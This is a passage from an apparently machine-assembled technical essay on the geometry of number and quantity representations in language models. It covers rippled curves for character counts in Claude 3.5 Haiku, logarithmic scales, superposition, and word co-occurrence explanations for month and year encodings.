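More room between values only helps against noise that enters after the model has made its estimate. The probe's error of about 5 characters is probably noise in Haiku's estimate itself. If Haiku estimates 47 characters for a line of text that has 42, it will store 47, and neither a longer straight line nor a curve will correct the mistake. An error of 5 characters also leaves only about 30 distinguishable steps at that layer, instead of 150. A centred straight line of 30 steps extends 15 steps from the origin, while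 a circle of 30 steps has a radius of about 5, so the pressure to bend is much weaker than the example with 150 steps suggests. It would increase in later layers, where the estimate becomes more precise.

### Could the model use a logarithmic scale?

A logarithmic scale uses most of the line for small values and squeezes the large ones together, which can make the line much shorter. Suppose a model only has to distinguish numbers that differ by at least 20 percent. The range from 1 to 1,000 then contains 38 distinguishable steps, since 1.2 to the power of 38 is about 1,000. A centred line would extend 19 steps in each direction, compared with 500 if the model had to separate every whole number.

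Efficient coding, a theory from neuroscience, gives a reason to expect this kind of spacing for ordinary numbers. Under this theory, a system with limited capacity should give the most room to the values that occur most often. If the frequency of a number n falls in proportion to 1/n, the best spacing is logarithmic. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* counted about six million whole numbers in web text and found that frequency fell roughly as 1/n to the power 0.77, which is close enough to 1/n for the theory to predict an approximately logarithmic scale.

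The compressed number lines that AlQuabeh and colleagues found in several models are consistent with this. But the first principal component, which formed those lines, accounted for only 31 to 60 percent of the variance in the activations, so a logarithmic line may be only part of how these models store numbers.

A logarithmic scale would be a poor choice for breaking lines, because one character matters as much at 149 as at 9. To keep 149 and 150 one unit apart, a logarithmic scale would have to be about 750 units long, five times the length of an evenly spaced one. Haiku's representation seems to fall between the two, since its features cover wider ranges at higher character counts.

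### How finely does a model need to know a quantity?

The argument becomes circular if researchers infer the required resolution from the shape, saying that the model needed only a rough value when they find a line and a precise one when they find a curve. To test the argument, they need to know the required resolution before they look at the shape.

We can estimate the resolution that line breaking needs from the task alone, without considering the geometry of the representation. English words take up about six characters on average, including the space. A model whose count is one character too high will therefore break the line too early on about one line in six, when a word ends exactly at the limit. An error of five characters would misplace the break on most lines. Line widths vary, so nearly any count could be the one at the limit, and the model benefits from a resolution of about one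 character across the whole range.

Nobody has made a similar estimate for latitude or release dates. Text rarely depends on whether a town lies at 48 or 49 degrees north, so a rough latitude is probably enough for most predictions. It is less clear that a rough date is enough, because completing a sentence such as "the film came out in" requires an exact year. One could test this by blurring the encoding of a quantity by increasing amounts and measuring when the model's predictions start to get worse.

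Researchers can't safely infer the resolution from the geometry either, because a model can arrange values in order without being able to use that order to compare them. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* also tested whether two models could judge which of two amounts was larger, such as "three dozen" or "twenty-eight". Llama 3 8B could do this for numbers that differed by about 20 percent, while Mistral 7B showed no comparable threshold. For lengths of time and distances, neither model did better than guessing, even though their activations were arranged on a roughly logarithmic scale at all 16 layers in the main analysis. In early layers, pushing activations along the direction for size changed the models' comparisons 4.1 times as much as pushing them in random directions. In later layers, where the logarithmic pattern was clearest, it changed them only 1.2 times as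 much.

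## How does the number of available dimensions shape the curve?

With four dimensions, a two-circle curve can store 150 values using much shorter vectors than a plain circle needs in two. More dimensions would help further, until every value has its own direction. A model that uses fewer dimensions than that has to compromise, and Gurnee and colleagues argue that this compromise produces the ripples and ringing in Claude 3.5 Haiku's representation of character count.

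### The ideal code needs many dimensions

If a model had unlimited dimensions, it could give each of the 150 counts its own perpendicular axis. But Gurnee and colleagues point out that a small error in the model's estimate would then move the activation as far as a large one. It would be better for each count's vector to be similar to its neighbours' and perpendicular to all the others.

That ideal still needs many dimensions. If any two counts more than five apart must have perpendicular vectors, then the vectors for 1, 7, 13 and so on up to 145 are all perpendicular to one another, and those 25 vectors need 25 dimensions. The number of dimensions needed therefore grows with the number of distinguishable steps. Haiku's average activations lie almost entirely in six dimensions, so they can't have this pattern of similarities.

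### Twelve values in five dimensions

A smaller example shows what a model loses when it has too few dimensions. The example uses twelve values arranged in a circle, such as the months, so that there are no ends. In the ideal code, each value has a similarity of 1 with itself, 0.5 with each of its two neighbours and 0 with the other nine. These similarities form a 12-by-12 similarity matrix in which each row is the row above shifted by one place.

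The eigenvectors of such a matrix are Fourier modes, meaning that if we multiply the matrix by a sine or cosine wave, we get the same wave back at a different size. A cosine wave with m full cycles round the circle has the value cos(30°mj) at place j, and row j of the matrix turns it into

0.5 cos(30°m(j − 1)) + cos(30°mj) + 0.5 cos(30°m(j + 1)) = (1 + cos 30°m) × cos(30°mj)

The factor 1 + cos 30°m is the wave's weight in the ideal code. Sine waves have the same weights, so most frequencies take up two dimensions:

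| Cycles round the circle | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 2 | 1.87 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Dimensions | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The wave with six cycles has no weight, so the ideal code needs eleven dimensions. If the model has only k dimensions, keeping the k eigenvectors with the largest weights minimizes the squared error from the ideal matrix, summed over all 144 entries. That error equals the sum of the squares of the dropped weights. With five dimensions, keeping the waves with zero, one and two cycles leaves an error of 2.5. Replacing the two-cycle waves with the three-cycle ones would double the error to 5.0.

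The five coordinates of value n are then

0.41, 0.56 cos(30°n), 0.56 sin(30°n), 0.5 cos(60°n), 0.5 sin(60°n)

Apart from the constant, this is another two-circle curve, which goes once round the first circle and twice round the second. PCA subtracts the average activation, which removes the constant, so a plot of the first two components shows a plain circle. The third component rises and falls twice on each lap, and these ripples bend the circle into a loop like the rim of a saddle. Karkada and colleagues use the same ordering, with the slowest waves in the largest components, to explain why two-dimensional plots of word representations show circles and three-dimensional plots show ripples.

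### Why similarity falls and then rises again

Dropping waves also changes how similar the twelve values are. The table gives the cosine similarity of two values by how many places apart they are.

| Dimensions kept | 1 apart | 2 apart | 3 apart | 4 apart | 5 apart | 6 apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 (the ideal) | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.63 | 0.03 | −0.09 | 0.06 | 0.02 | −0.07 |
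| 5 | 0.77 | 0.27 | −0.11 | −0.16 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.02 | −0.21 | −0.30 |

The ideal similarity is a narrow peak. Waves of every frequency add up at the peak and cancel each other everywhere else. Without the highest-frequency waves, the peak gets wider and the cancellation is incomplete, so the similarity swings below zero and back above it, an effect called ringing. The same happens when a filter removes the high frequencies from an audio signal with a sudden jump.

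In three dimensions the code is a plain circle, and similarity falls steadily to the opposite side. With seven dimensions, similarity oscillates more often than with five, but by smaller amounts, and with eleven it doesn't oscillate. This oscillation, called ringing, therefore suggests that a code is sharper than a plain circle and has fewer dimensions than the ideal requires.

A model could also fit a curve into six dimensions without ringing if similarity fell off smoothly over a wide range. A wide, smooth peak contains hardly any fast waves, so dropping them changes little. The ringing in Haiku suggests that the model separates nearby counts more sharply than that. The ringing also gets stronger over the first four layers, as nearby counts become easier to tell apart, which this account predicts.

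Gurnee and colleagues repeated the calculation, reducing 150 dimensions to five, and the result had both ringing and ripples. On Haiku's real curve, waves explained at most 10 percent less of the variance than the same number of principal components, which explain as much variance as any set of that many directions can. Some shortfall is expected because a wave treats all counts alike, while Haiku's features cover wider ranges at higher counts.

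False similarity between distant counts doesn't necessarily do much harm. An attention head uses the softmax function, which makes each value's share of attention proportional to the exponential of its similarity score. Suppose a head multiplies the similarities in the five-dimensional code by 10. The adjacent value then gets about a tenth of the attention that the matching value gets, and a value on the opposite side of the circle, with a similarity of 0.15, gets about one five-thousandth. Gurnee and colleagues also credit the softmax with protecting Haiku's heads from the ringing.

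### A hundred points on a sphere

The wave calculation starts from a target for every similarity and solves for the best fit. Gurnee and colleagues also wanted to know whether ripples would appear if the points had to find their own positions, so they ran a physical simulation. It works as follows:

- A hundred points, numbered in a circle, start on the surface of a sphere in six dimensions.
- Each point attracts the six nearest in number on either side, a width chosen to match the error of about five characters in the probes on Haiku.
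- Each point repels all the others.
- The points move under these forces, with some friction, and the program puts them back on the sphere after every step.

The points settled into a rippled loop, and the similarities between them showed two rings. Narrowing the zone of attraction or adding dimensions bent the curve more and strengthened the ringing. With more points and a relatively narrower zone, the curve winds so tightly that it nearly fills the sphere.

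In the wave calculation, by contrast, adding enough dimensions removes the ringing. The two results are compatible because the simulation has only three to eight dimensions, and the ideal arrangement needs 14 to make every seventh point perpendicular.

In three dimensions, the points form a curve like the seam of a baseball. Gurnee and colleagues compare this curve to Modell and colleagues' plots of colours, dates and years. The resemblance is weak evidence that those models had only three dimensions available, because Modell and colleagues chose to plot three components, and any code built from slow waves would look like a wavy loop in such a plot.

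The simulation sometimes gets stuck in a poor arrangement, especially in three dimensions, where a curve on the sphere's surface easily crosses itself and the repelling points can't pass through one another. Widening the zone of attraction and then narrowing it usually fixes this. Training a language model could in principle get stuck in a similar way, so the curve in a real model may not be the best one, even by the simulation's standard.

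### What the curve is optimal for

Gurnee and colleagues describe rippled curves as an optimal trade-off between the number of dimensions and how well values can be told apart. The wave calculation supports a precise but narrow version of this claim, that among curves limited to k dimensions, the rippled curve matches the ideal similarities with the smallest squared error. The simulation supports a looser claim, that a system of attractions and repulsions settles into ripples.

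Haiku was trained to predict the next token, and nobody has shown that the curve with the smallest squared error is the best one for that purpose. It may not be, because the squared error weights every pair of counts equally. Most pairs are far apart, so minimizing the error depends heavily on keeping distant counts close to perpendicular. If the softmax removes most of the interference between distant counts anyway, a model might do better to accept more of it in exchange for a sharper peak.

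Training on prediction alone can produce an ordered curve. In *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, Chaudhari trained a small transformer to predict line breaks in synthetic text with a fixed line width. A one-dimensional ordered curve for the character count emerged abruptly during training, at about the time the model began to place line breaks accurately. The timing links the curve to the task, but it doesn't show that the curve's exact shape is the best one available.

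The wave calculation and the simulation also predict different curves. In the wave code, a single linear map moves every value along by one place. For the twelve values in five dimensions, the map turns the first circle by 30 degrees and the second by 60. The curves from the simulation generally have no such map. Haiku's curve has one, and the attention heads that detect the end of a line use it to match each character count with a slightly larger line width. This favours the wave code as a description of Haiku's curve. The calculations a model has to do may therefore help determine the curve's shape, and an explanation based only on storage leaves them out.

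### A toy network with an adjustable scale

To find out what training favours, researchers can train small networks on tasks where they control how finely the network has to tell values apart. Olah and Batson did this in their 2023 toy model for Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*. They arranged a large number of features evenly round a circle and gave each data point a random angle θ and a random strength m. The feature at angle φ then had the value

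m × cos((φ − θ)/ℓ) if φ is within 90° × ℓ of θ, and 0 otherwise

The length scale ℓ sets how local the features are. With ℓ = 1, each data point activates half the circle. With ℓ = 0.1, it activates only the features within 9 degrees. The network had to squeeze the full list of feature values x into a few dimensions and then rebuild it as

output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

where W is a matrix of learned weights, b is a learned constant for each feature, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

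When ℓ is 1, two dimensions are enough because the network can place each feature at its own angle on a circle. The compressed vector for a data point then has the angle θ and a length proportional to m. Reading it along the direction for φ gives a multiple of m cos(φ − θ), and the ReLU removes the negative half, which leaves almost exactly the original list. When ℓ is 0.1, the same circle gives a response that is far too broad. A negative b can trim the response, but the trimmed width then depends on m and can't be right for both weak and strong data points, so the network makes errors unless it has more dimensions.

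As Olah and Batson varied the length scale, they saw what they called "emergent discretization", in which the network represents a continuous circle with separate units. They speculated that this may be what researchers are actually describing when they talk about features. But they called the results extremely preliminary, and saw hints that the discretization at the smallest length scale was a failure of training rather than the best solution.

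It isn't clear that anything similar happens in Haiku, where the separate units come from the crosscoder and the average activations follow a smooth curve. In Anthropic's July 2024 updates, Olah drew a more modest lesson from the toy model, citing it as an early look at why a network might bend a curve more than its basic shape requires. Nearby points on a smooth curve lie in nearly the same direction, and the model may need more separation to distinguish them.

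### Recognising a value and comparing it with others

Overlap between the vectors for a wide range of values is sometimes useful. A model can use the overlap between vectors for nearby years to judge whether 1620 is closer to 1600 or to 1700, which it couldn't do if the vectors were all perpendicular. *Bound by semanticity* (Nurisso, Fernando and colleagues, 2025) calculates how much accuracy at recognising values a system has to give up to compare them more accurately.

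In the basic set-up, the system receives two items and a probe. In the comparison task, it has to pick the item closer to the probe. In the identification task, the probe is identical to one of the items, and the system has to pick that item. In both tasks, it chooses each item with a probability proportional to that item's similarity to the probe. To simplify the calculations, similarity is 1 within a distance ε and 0 beyond it. Let b be the share of all values that lie within ε of a given value, and assume that b is the same for every value.

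In the identification task, the wrong item also lies within ε with probability b, and the system then has to guess, so its overall chance of being right is 1 − b/2. In the comparison task, the system is always right if exactly one item is within ε, which happens with probability 2b(1 − b), and otherwise it guesses. Its overall chance of being right is 1/2 + b − b².

| Share of values within reach (b) | Correct comparisons | Correct identifications |
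|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 59% | 95% |
| 0.25 | 69% | 88% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 75% |
| 0.75 | 69% | 63% |

A system that only has to identify values should keep similarity as narrow as possible, but one that also has to compare them should widen it, up to half of the range. Beyond that, both scores fall. The exact trade-off depends on similarity being all-or-nothing. If similarity instead falls in a straight line to zero, the best comparison score is 81 percent, and the identification score at that point is also 81 percent.

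The trade-off also depends on the assumption that the system cannot detect weak similarities. If similarity fell off exponentially and the system could compare even the tiniest values exactly, a steeper fall would push both scores towards 100 percent. Nurisso and colleagues argue that noise, limited numerical precision and ReLUs prevent this in practice.

One test of the theory used a small ReLU network with 50 values and 10 dimensions. When the network was trained to rebuild its input, it made the 50 vectors as close to perpendicular as it could, with random-looking interference left over. When it was trained to compare values on a circle, the similarity between vectors fell roughly linearly with distance. Beyond a certain distance, the inner products were negative, and the ReLU set them to zero. The number of dimensions was the same in both cases, so a shortage of dimensions wasn't enough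 to put the values in order; the task also had to reward treating neighbours as similar.

Nurisso and colleagues looked for the same limit in three language models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. They gave each model two people's birth years, from 20 to 200 years either side of a date between 1500 and 1700, and asked which person was born closer to a third year. All three models did worse as the third year moved further from the other two. A model that placed years on a line and compared the third year with the midpoint should have done better on distant years. The pattern fits similarities between years that fade out after about 70 to 80 years. It would also fit a model that subtracts the years and then compares the two gaps with an error that grows with their size. The experiment didn't examine the models' activations.

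### When extra dimensions remove the circle

The idea of storing more features than there are dimensions, known as superposition, comes from the toy models of Elhage and colleagues. They trained a network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually all present, the network kept the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. When each feature was usually absent, the network stored more of them, in directions that were not all perpendicular. Two features that are not perpendicular interfere, because one makes the other look slightly active, but this rarely matters if they are rarely present together. A ReLU can also filter out small interference.

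These features were mostly independent of one another, so the best layout kept them as far apart as possible, and there was no reason for an ordered circle. Prieto and colleagues gave the features correlations instead. Their first test used twelve features in a cycle, each more likely to appear with its neighbours, and a network with m dimensions:

| Dimensions (m) | Layout with a ReLU |
|---|---|
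| Fewer than 6 | Circle in the order of the cycle |
| 6 to 10 | Pairs of features pointing in opposite directions |
| 12 | Every feature perpendicular to the others |

With few dimensions, interference between features helps the network, because features that occur together help reconstruct each other if they point in similar directions. With more dimensions, the network can store the features more accurately as opposite pairs and use the ReLU to remove the interference. With twelve dimensions, the features don't need to share dimensions.

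Extra dimensions gave the curve more ripples in the simulation by Gurnee and colleagues, but they removed the circle altogether in this network. The points in the simulation attract their neighbours however many dimensions are available, whereas the network only has to rebuild its input and puts neighbours together when that saves space. Because Haiku's count is noisy, keeping neighbouring counts similar is useful even with dimensions to spare, so the simulation is probably closer to Haiku's situation.

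Prieto and colleagues repeated the experiment with the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, excluding very common ones such as prepositions. Each input listed which of these words appeared in a stretch of text. With 1,000 dimensions, the network arranged the months in a circle and placed "Christmas" and "summer" near the months they tend to appear with. "December" then helps the network rebuild "Christmas", and if every month appears in a text, the months' effects on "Christmas" nearly cancel out.

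The months stopped forming a circle as the network grew. Their vectors became nearly perpendicular to one another at a size where the first ten Roman numerals still formed an ordered pattern. Prieto and colleagues attribute such differences to how often words appear and how they correlate. A network can therefore have too few dimensions for one quantity but enough for another.

A model might keep an ordered, low-dimensional layout even when it has more dimensions than it needs, because most language models are trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Storing each of d features at full strength in m dimensions and filtering out the interference requires squared weights that add up to about d, while using the m largest principal components requires only m. For twelve features on a circle in two dimensions, the sums are about 12 and 2. In the word experiment, clusters of related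 words faded as the network grew from 200 to 800 dimensions, but returned when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay.

A text can mention December and January together, but a token has only one character count. The argument from correlation therefore applies to Haiku only through features that cover overlapping ranges of counts, such as the ten from the crosscoder.

### What makes dimensions scarce?

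Even the smallest Llama 2 has 4,096 dimensions, so it could give each character count from 1 to 150 its own axis and use less than 4 percent of them. The usual explanation for why a model would use fewer is that it has far more to store than counts. Olah notes in Anthropic's July 2024 updates that a sparse autoencoder had found 13 million features in a version of Claude. These included some neighbourhoods of San Francisco, but Claude also has information about small coffee shops and street intersections there. He estimates that there are at least a hundred such places for every neighbourhood, which suggests at least a hundred times as many features in total, or more than a billion.

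But rare features take up surprisingly little room. Elhage and colleagues derived a lower bound on the number of dimensions their toy model needs to recover its features accurately. It grows in proportion to

k × log(n/k)

where n is the total number of features and k is the largest number active at once. If 100 features are active at a time, going from 13 million features to 1.3 billion raises the bound by only about 40 percent. Doubling the number of active features raises it by about 90 percent. What fills up a model's dimensions is mainly how much it has to represent at the same moment.

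The model represents a character count at almost every token, along with the token's length, its position and information about the meaning of the text. If the count used 150 axes, each axis would be inactive for most of the text, and rare features could share it. But the count would always be active on some of those axes and would interfere with the features that shared them. A curve in six dimensions confines the interference to those six. On this view, the curve helps more by limiting interference than by using fewer dimensions.

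None of this measures how scarce dimensions are in a real language model. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) describes the limits in the toy setting, where features can all be perpendicular if there are no more of them than dimensions, but otherwise some have to overlap. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) assumes that models have more features than dimensions, and uses 1,000 features with 10 to 100 dimensions. In both papers, the researchers chose how scarce the dimensions were. Nobody has measured how much worse Haiku would predict text if the count used ten dimensions, or how much better it would predict other things if the count used three.

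The parts of the model that build the curve may also limit how many dimensions it has. The output of each important attention head in Haiku's layer 0 is nearly one-dimensional, so five heads can produce a curve in about five dimensions at most, however wide the residual stream is. Adding dimensions would require more heads, or later heads that work on the curved estimate, as those in layer 1 do. In a model with a wider residual stream and the same number of heads, the curve should have about as many dimensions as before if the heads are the bottleneck, and more if room in the residual stream is.

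## Can word statistics explain the difference?

Karkada and colleagues argue that the shapes of a model's representations come from how often words appear together in its training text. "January" appears near "February" more often than near "August", and years close together in time appear together more often than distant ones. If they are right, a model could place years on a curve even if its tasks never required it to distinguish 1987 from 1988, whereas explanations based on resolution or spare dimensions start from what those tasks require.

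### From word pairs to positions

Karkada and colleagues prove their results for word embeddings, which learn only from which words occur near each other. Let P_i be the frequency of word i, and P_ij the frequency with which words i and j occur together. They counted pairs up to 16 words apart and gave closer pairs more weight. Two unrelated words would occur together with frequency P_i × P_j, so the co-occurrence matrix measures how far each pair departs from that:

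M_ij = 2 × (P_ij − P_i P_j) / (P_ij + P_i P_j)

A pair of words has an entry of 0 in M if the words occur together as often as chance predicts, 1 if they occur together three times as often as chance predicts, and −2 if they never occur together. Training adjusts the word vectors until the dot product of any two is close to that pair's entry in M, so words that often occur together get similar vectors.

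The central assumption concerns words that name values of one quantity, such as the months. For these words, M_ij depends only on the distance between the two values. March and April should be as strongly associated as October and November. If C(d) is the association at distance d, and the embedding has enough dimensions to match M exactly, then

(distance between the two vectors)² = 2C(0) − 2C(d)

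The function C therefore fixes the distance between every pair of vectors, and with it the whole shape.

### The curves for months and years

In Wikipedia, Karkada and colleagues found that the association falls off roughly exponentially with distance, for months and for years:

C(d) = exp(−d/σ)

Here σ is the correlation length, the distance at which the association has dropped to 37 percent of its starting value. For months, the calculation adds up the contributions from going round the year more than once, because a text that mentions April and January may mean the January before or the one after.

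They measure the quantity by a coordinate x that runs from −1 to 1, so a σ of 2 equals the whole range. The principal components of the embeddings are then sine and cosine waves in x, and the size of the nth wave is

a_n = √(2σ / (1 + σ²k_n²))

where k_n is the wave's frequency. Waves with a frequency well below 1/σ all have nearly the same size, and beyond that point the size falls in proportion to 1/k_n. A short correlation length therefore produces strong ripples.

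The year is a closed loop, so only whole numbers of waves fit, and the frequencies are k_n = πn. Each frequency has a sine and a cosine, which together trace a circle. If σ is 1 (six months), the circle traced twice a year has about half the radius of the circle traced once.

Historical years form an open scale, where the waves don't have to join up at the ends. For odd n, the frequencies satisfy

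k_n = (n + 1)π/2 − arctan(σk_n)

A similar rule for even n gives values close to nπ/2. With a correlation length equal to the range, the largest components are:

| Component | Waves across the range | Size (a_n) | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 52% |
| 2 | 1.02 | 0.31 | 18% |
| 3 | 1.53 | 0.21 | 8% |
| 4 | 2.01 | 0.16 | 5% |

The first component rises steadily over most of the range, and the second falls and then rises, so plotting one against the other gives a horseshoe. Statisticians knew this shape long before anyone found it in language models. *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods* (2008) derives the same sines and cosines from an exponential fall-off.

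### When does the curve straighten?

A longer correlation length might seem to make the curve straighter, since the association then changes little over the range. Karkada and colleagues don't examine this, so the comparison below is a new calculation.

Start with the exponential. When σ is much larger than the range, arctan(σk_n) approaches π/2, so k_n approaches nπ/2 for every n. The 1 in the formula for a_n becomes negligible, and the variance of the nth component is

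a_n² ≈ 2/(σk_n²) = 8/(π²σn²)

The correlation length now divides every component's variance by the same factor, so increasing it further shrinks the curve without changing its shape. The variance of the nth component stays proportional to 1/n², which puts 61 percent of the total in the first component. In this limit, the curve has the same shape as the earlier curve made of waves, on which a linear probe scored so well.

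Now suppose that the association falls off smoothly, as a Gaussian (bell curve):

C(d) = exp(−d²/σ²)

If σ is large, we can expand this for two values x and y:

C ≈ 1 − (x − y)²/σ² = 1 − x²/σ² − y²/σ² + 2xy/σ²

PCA subtracts the average vector, which removes the 1 and any term that depends on x alone or y alone. The remaining term, 2xy/σ², is the dot product of two points on a straight line with coordinates √2 × x/σ and √2 × y/σ. The terms omitted from the expansion are of order 1/σ⁴, and the variance of the second component is about 0.4/σ² times that of the first. When σ is ten times the range, that ratio is one in a thousand.

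| Correlation length | First component's share, exponential | First component's share, Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| Half the range | 45% | 74% |
| Equal to the range | 52% | 91% |
| Ten times the range | 60% | 99.9% |
| Limit of very long σ | 61% | 100% |

The two cases differ in how the association changes between close neighbours. An exponential has a sharp corner at d = 0, so the squared distance between two vectors, 2C(0) − 2C(d), grows in proportion to d when d is small. Doubling the difference between two values then multiplies the distance between their vectors by only 1.41, as on the curve made of waves. A Gaussian is flat at the top, so the squared distance grows in proportion to d², and doubling the difference doubles the distance, as it must on a straight line.

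*Spectral properties of kernel matrices in the flat limit* (Barthelmé and Usevich, 2019) proves the general result, which also holds for unevenly spaced values. The first eigenvector is a constant, which PCA removes. As a Gaussian gets wider, its second eigenvector approaches the coordinate itself, and the later eigenvalues shrink much faster than the second. For an exponential, all the eigenvalues after the first shrink at the same rate. The theorem also covers cases in between, and a fall-off only one degree smoother than the exponential eventually straightens the curve.

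Word statistics can therefore produce a straight line only if the association has no corner and stays strong across the whole range. In that case, a narrow range favours a line, as it does in the argument from distinguishable steps. The calculation does not depend on the resolution that the model needs.

### Months, years and states in trained models

Karkada and colleagues trained word embeddings on 2.7 billion words of English Wikipedia. They estimated σ from the word counts, calculated the curve and compared it with the embeddings. The months formed the predicted loop, and the years from 1700 to 2020 formed an open curve with the predicted ripples. Plots of one component of the years against another showed the expected patterns of crossed waves. The relative sizes of the components matched the theory, but the absolute sizes usually didn't. The simplest version of the theory assumes that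 M has no negative eigenvalues, but about half of the real matrix's eigenvalues are negative.

The curve for years has kinks at the First and Second World Wars, because Wikipedia has so many articles about those years that their associations no longer depend only on distance in time. The kinks support the theory in one respect, since they appear where the word counts break its assumption. "May" is also out of place, because it is a common verb as well as a month, and the researchers left it out when they calculated the principal components for the months.

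The same shapes appeared in Gemma 2 2B, a Google language model with about two billion parameters. In its activations at the last token of short prompts such as "In the year 1776", months formed a loop and years a rippled curve. When the prompt made clear that "May" was a month, its activation moved towards its proper place on the circle over successive layers. A word embedding can't make that correction because it has one vector for both meanings of "May". Years such as 1735, 1835 and 1935 also had similar activations, despite being a century or more apart, because Gemma's tokenizer splits years into single digits.

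Places have two coordinates, so the theory predicts a bent sheet. For the 48 contiguous US states, Karkada and colleagues assumed that the association between two states falls off exponentially with the distance between their centres. The largest predicted components vary slowly across the map. They found similar patterns in the word embeddings, in Gemma 2 2B and in EmbeddingGemma, a model that turns a whole text into one vector. This is weaker evidence than the results for months and years, because they both chose the constants in the fall-off and judged the match by eye. They also left out Gemma's largest component, which mostly separated states with two-token names, such as West Virginia, from the rest.

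In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) checked the months on a much smaller collection, 17 million words from Wikipedia. The distance between two months predicted their association with an R² of 0.87. The embeddings matched the theoretical positions with an average cosine similarity of 0.96, compared with 0.35 when the researchers shuffled the month names. Neighbouring months were typically 31 degrees apart on the main circle and 66 degrees apart on the second, close to the 30 and 60 that perfect symmetry would give.

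Storan and colleagues also extended the theory to other symmetries and applied it to 188 stars and constellations in Mistral Large 2. Other researchers had reported that this model places these objects on a sphere. Storan and colleagues also found the finer waves that the theory predicts on top of the sphere, and the same order of components in five of the seven models they examined. The pattern of word counts behind this shape is hard to find in ordinary text. In the 17 million words from Wikipedia, the association between two objects had almost no correlation with how close they are in the sky (0.01). In four stargazing guides totaling 131,000 words, the correlations ranged from 0.22 to 0.45. The prompts had asked about closeness in the sky, so a language model may be able to draw on the statistics of one kind of writing when the context calls for it.

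GPT-2's representations of years fit the theory less well, because Modell and colleagues found them unevenly spaced, with recent years further apart. Recent years have their own vocabulary and a much larger share of the text, so word statistics might still explain the spacing, but the theory would have to drop its assumption that every part of the scale is alike.

### The months without each other

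The circle does not come only from how often the months appear together. Karkada and colleagues set the association between every pair of months to zero, as if the months occurred together no more often than chance predicts. In embeddings with 1,000 dimensions for a vocabulary of 25,000 words, the months still formed a circle in the right order, and the similarities between them came close to the erased associations. The circle would have vanished if the embeddings had had as many dimensions as words, because they would then have reproduced the zeros.

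Other words supply the missing information. "Ski" appears more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the opposite, so the two months' positions follow from the words they appear with. When the researchers repeated the experiment with only the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words, the months again came out in order, but not with the number words from "one" to "seventeen", which aren't tied to a season. As more seasonal words were used, the error fell roughly in proportion to one over the square root of their number.

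Many words depend on one hidden variable, the time of year. The largest eigenvalues of M grow with the number of such words, while pairs of months account for only 144 of its 625 million entries. Erasing those entries therefore barely affects the largest components, which a smaller embedding keeps.

### Names that share a vocabulary

This matters for the quantities that researchers have reported on straight lines. Two songs from 1974 may never appear in the same article, but both appear near words typical of the 1970s. To describe the months, Karkada and colleagues give each word i a peak time t_i and make its frequency at time t proportional to

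1 + g(t − t_i)

where g is a hump centred on zero. The association between two words then depends on how much their humps overlap.

With the calculation above, this gives a condition for a straight line that isn't in their paper. Suppose each word is common during a fixed period and rarer by a constant amount outside it. A small shift in one period then reduces the overlap in proportion to the shift, so the association has a corner and the encoding stays curved. If words come in and go out of use gradually, a small shift reduces the overlap only in proportion to the square of the shift. The association then has no corner, and the encoding approaches a straight line once the humps are much wider than the range. Vocabulary related to climate might vary that gradually with latitude. "Disco" is common for perhaps a decade of a 70-year range, so words like it would bend the encoding of release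 dates. Nobody has checked this by measuring the humps for places or songs.

We do know that word associations carry much of what linear probes find. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated Gurnee and Tegmark's tests for places around the world and historical figures, replacing the model's activations with fixed word vectors. Averaging the vectors of the words in a name gave an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death. He also used Wikipedia2Vec, which gives every Wikipedia article its own vector, so that two people with the same name don't get mixed up. For the places and people that have such a vector, the scores were:

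| Source of the vectors | R², latitude | R², longitude | Median error, places | R², year of death | Median error, death |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia2Vec, average of the name's words | 0.61 | 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, one vector per article | 0.79 | 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.77 | 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.89 | 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

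The article vectors have an advantage, because a language model has to identify the person or place from the name alone. Even so, fixed associations are slightly less accurate than Llama 2 on year of death and much less precise about places.

Most of the accuracy comes from sorting names into the right country or century. Placing every town at the average position of its country would score 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. Within a single century, the correlation between Llama 2's predicted and true years of death was only 0.12. After Barenholtz removed from the activations everything that the country or century could predict, the original probes' R² fell to 0.01 or less. A new probe could still roughly order places within a country, with a correlation of 0.55 for latitude, but it could hardly order people within a century.

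For year of death, the evidence for a line mostly shows that the centuries are in order, since separate directions for each century would give a similar score. But Llama 2 also seems to encode, weakly, some of the scale beyond these groups. When Barenholtz left out a fifth of the historical figures at a time, in blocks of neighbouring death years, Llama 2 still had an R² of 0.19 for the missing periods, whereas all the fixed vectors scored below zero.

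*Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) reports that longitude appears to be encoded non-linearly in the final layer.

### Quantities that no word names

Some ordered encodings arise without any helpful associations in the data. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network on pairs of the 1,000 largest US cities to answer questions such as whether Seattle is north-west of Denver. No pair appeared more than once, so no two cities were more strongly associated than any others. The network nevertheless learned coordinates that a linear probe could read with an R² of 0.98 for cities left out of the probe's training. Keeping only the directions that encode the coordinates lowered the network's accuracy from 98 to 93 percent, while removing those directions lowered it to 22 percent. Training the network to compare positions was enough to make it encode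 the coordinates along straight lines.

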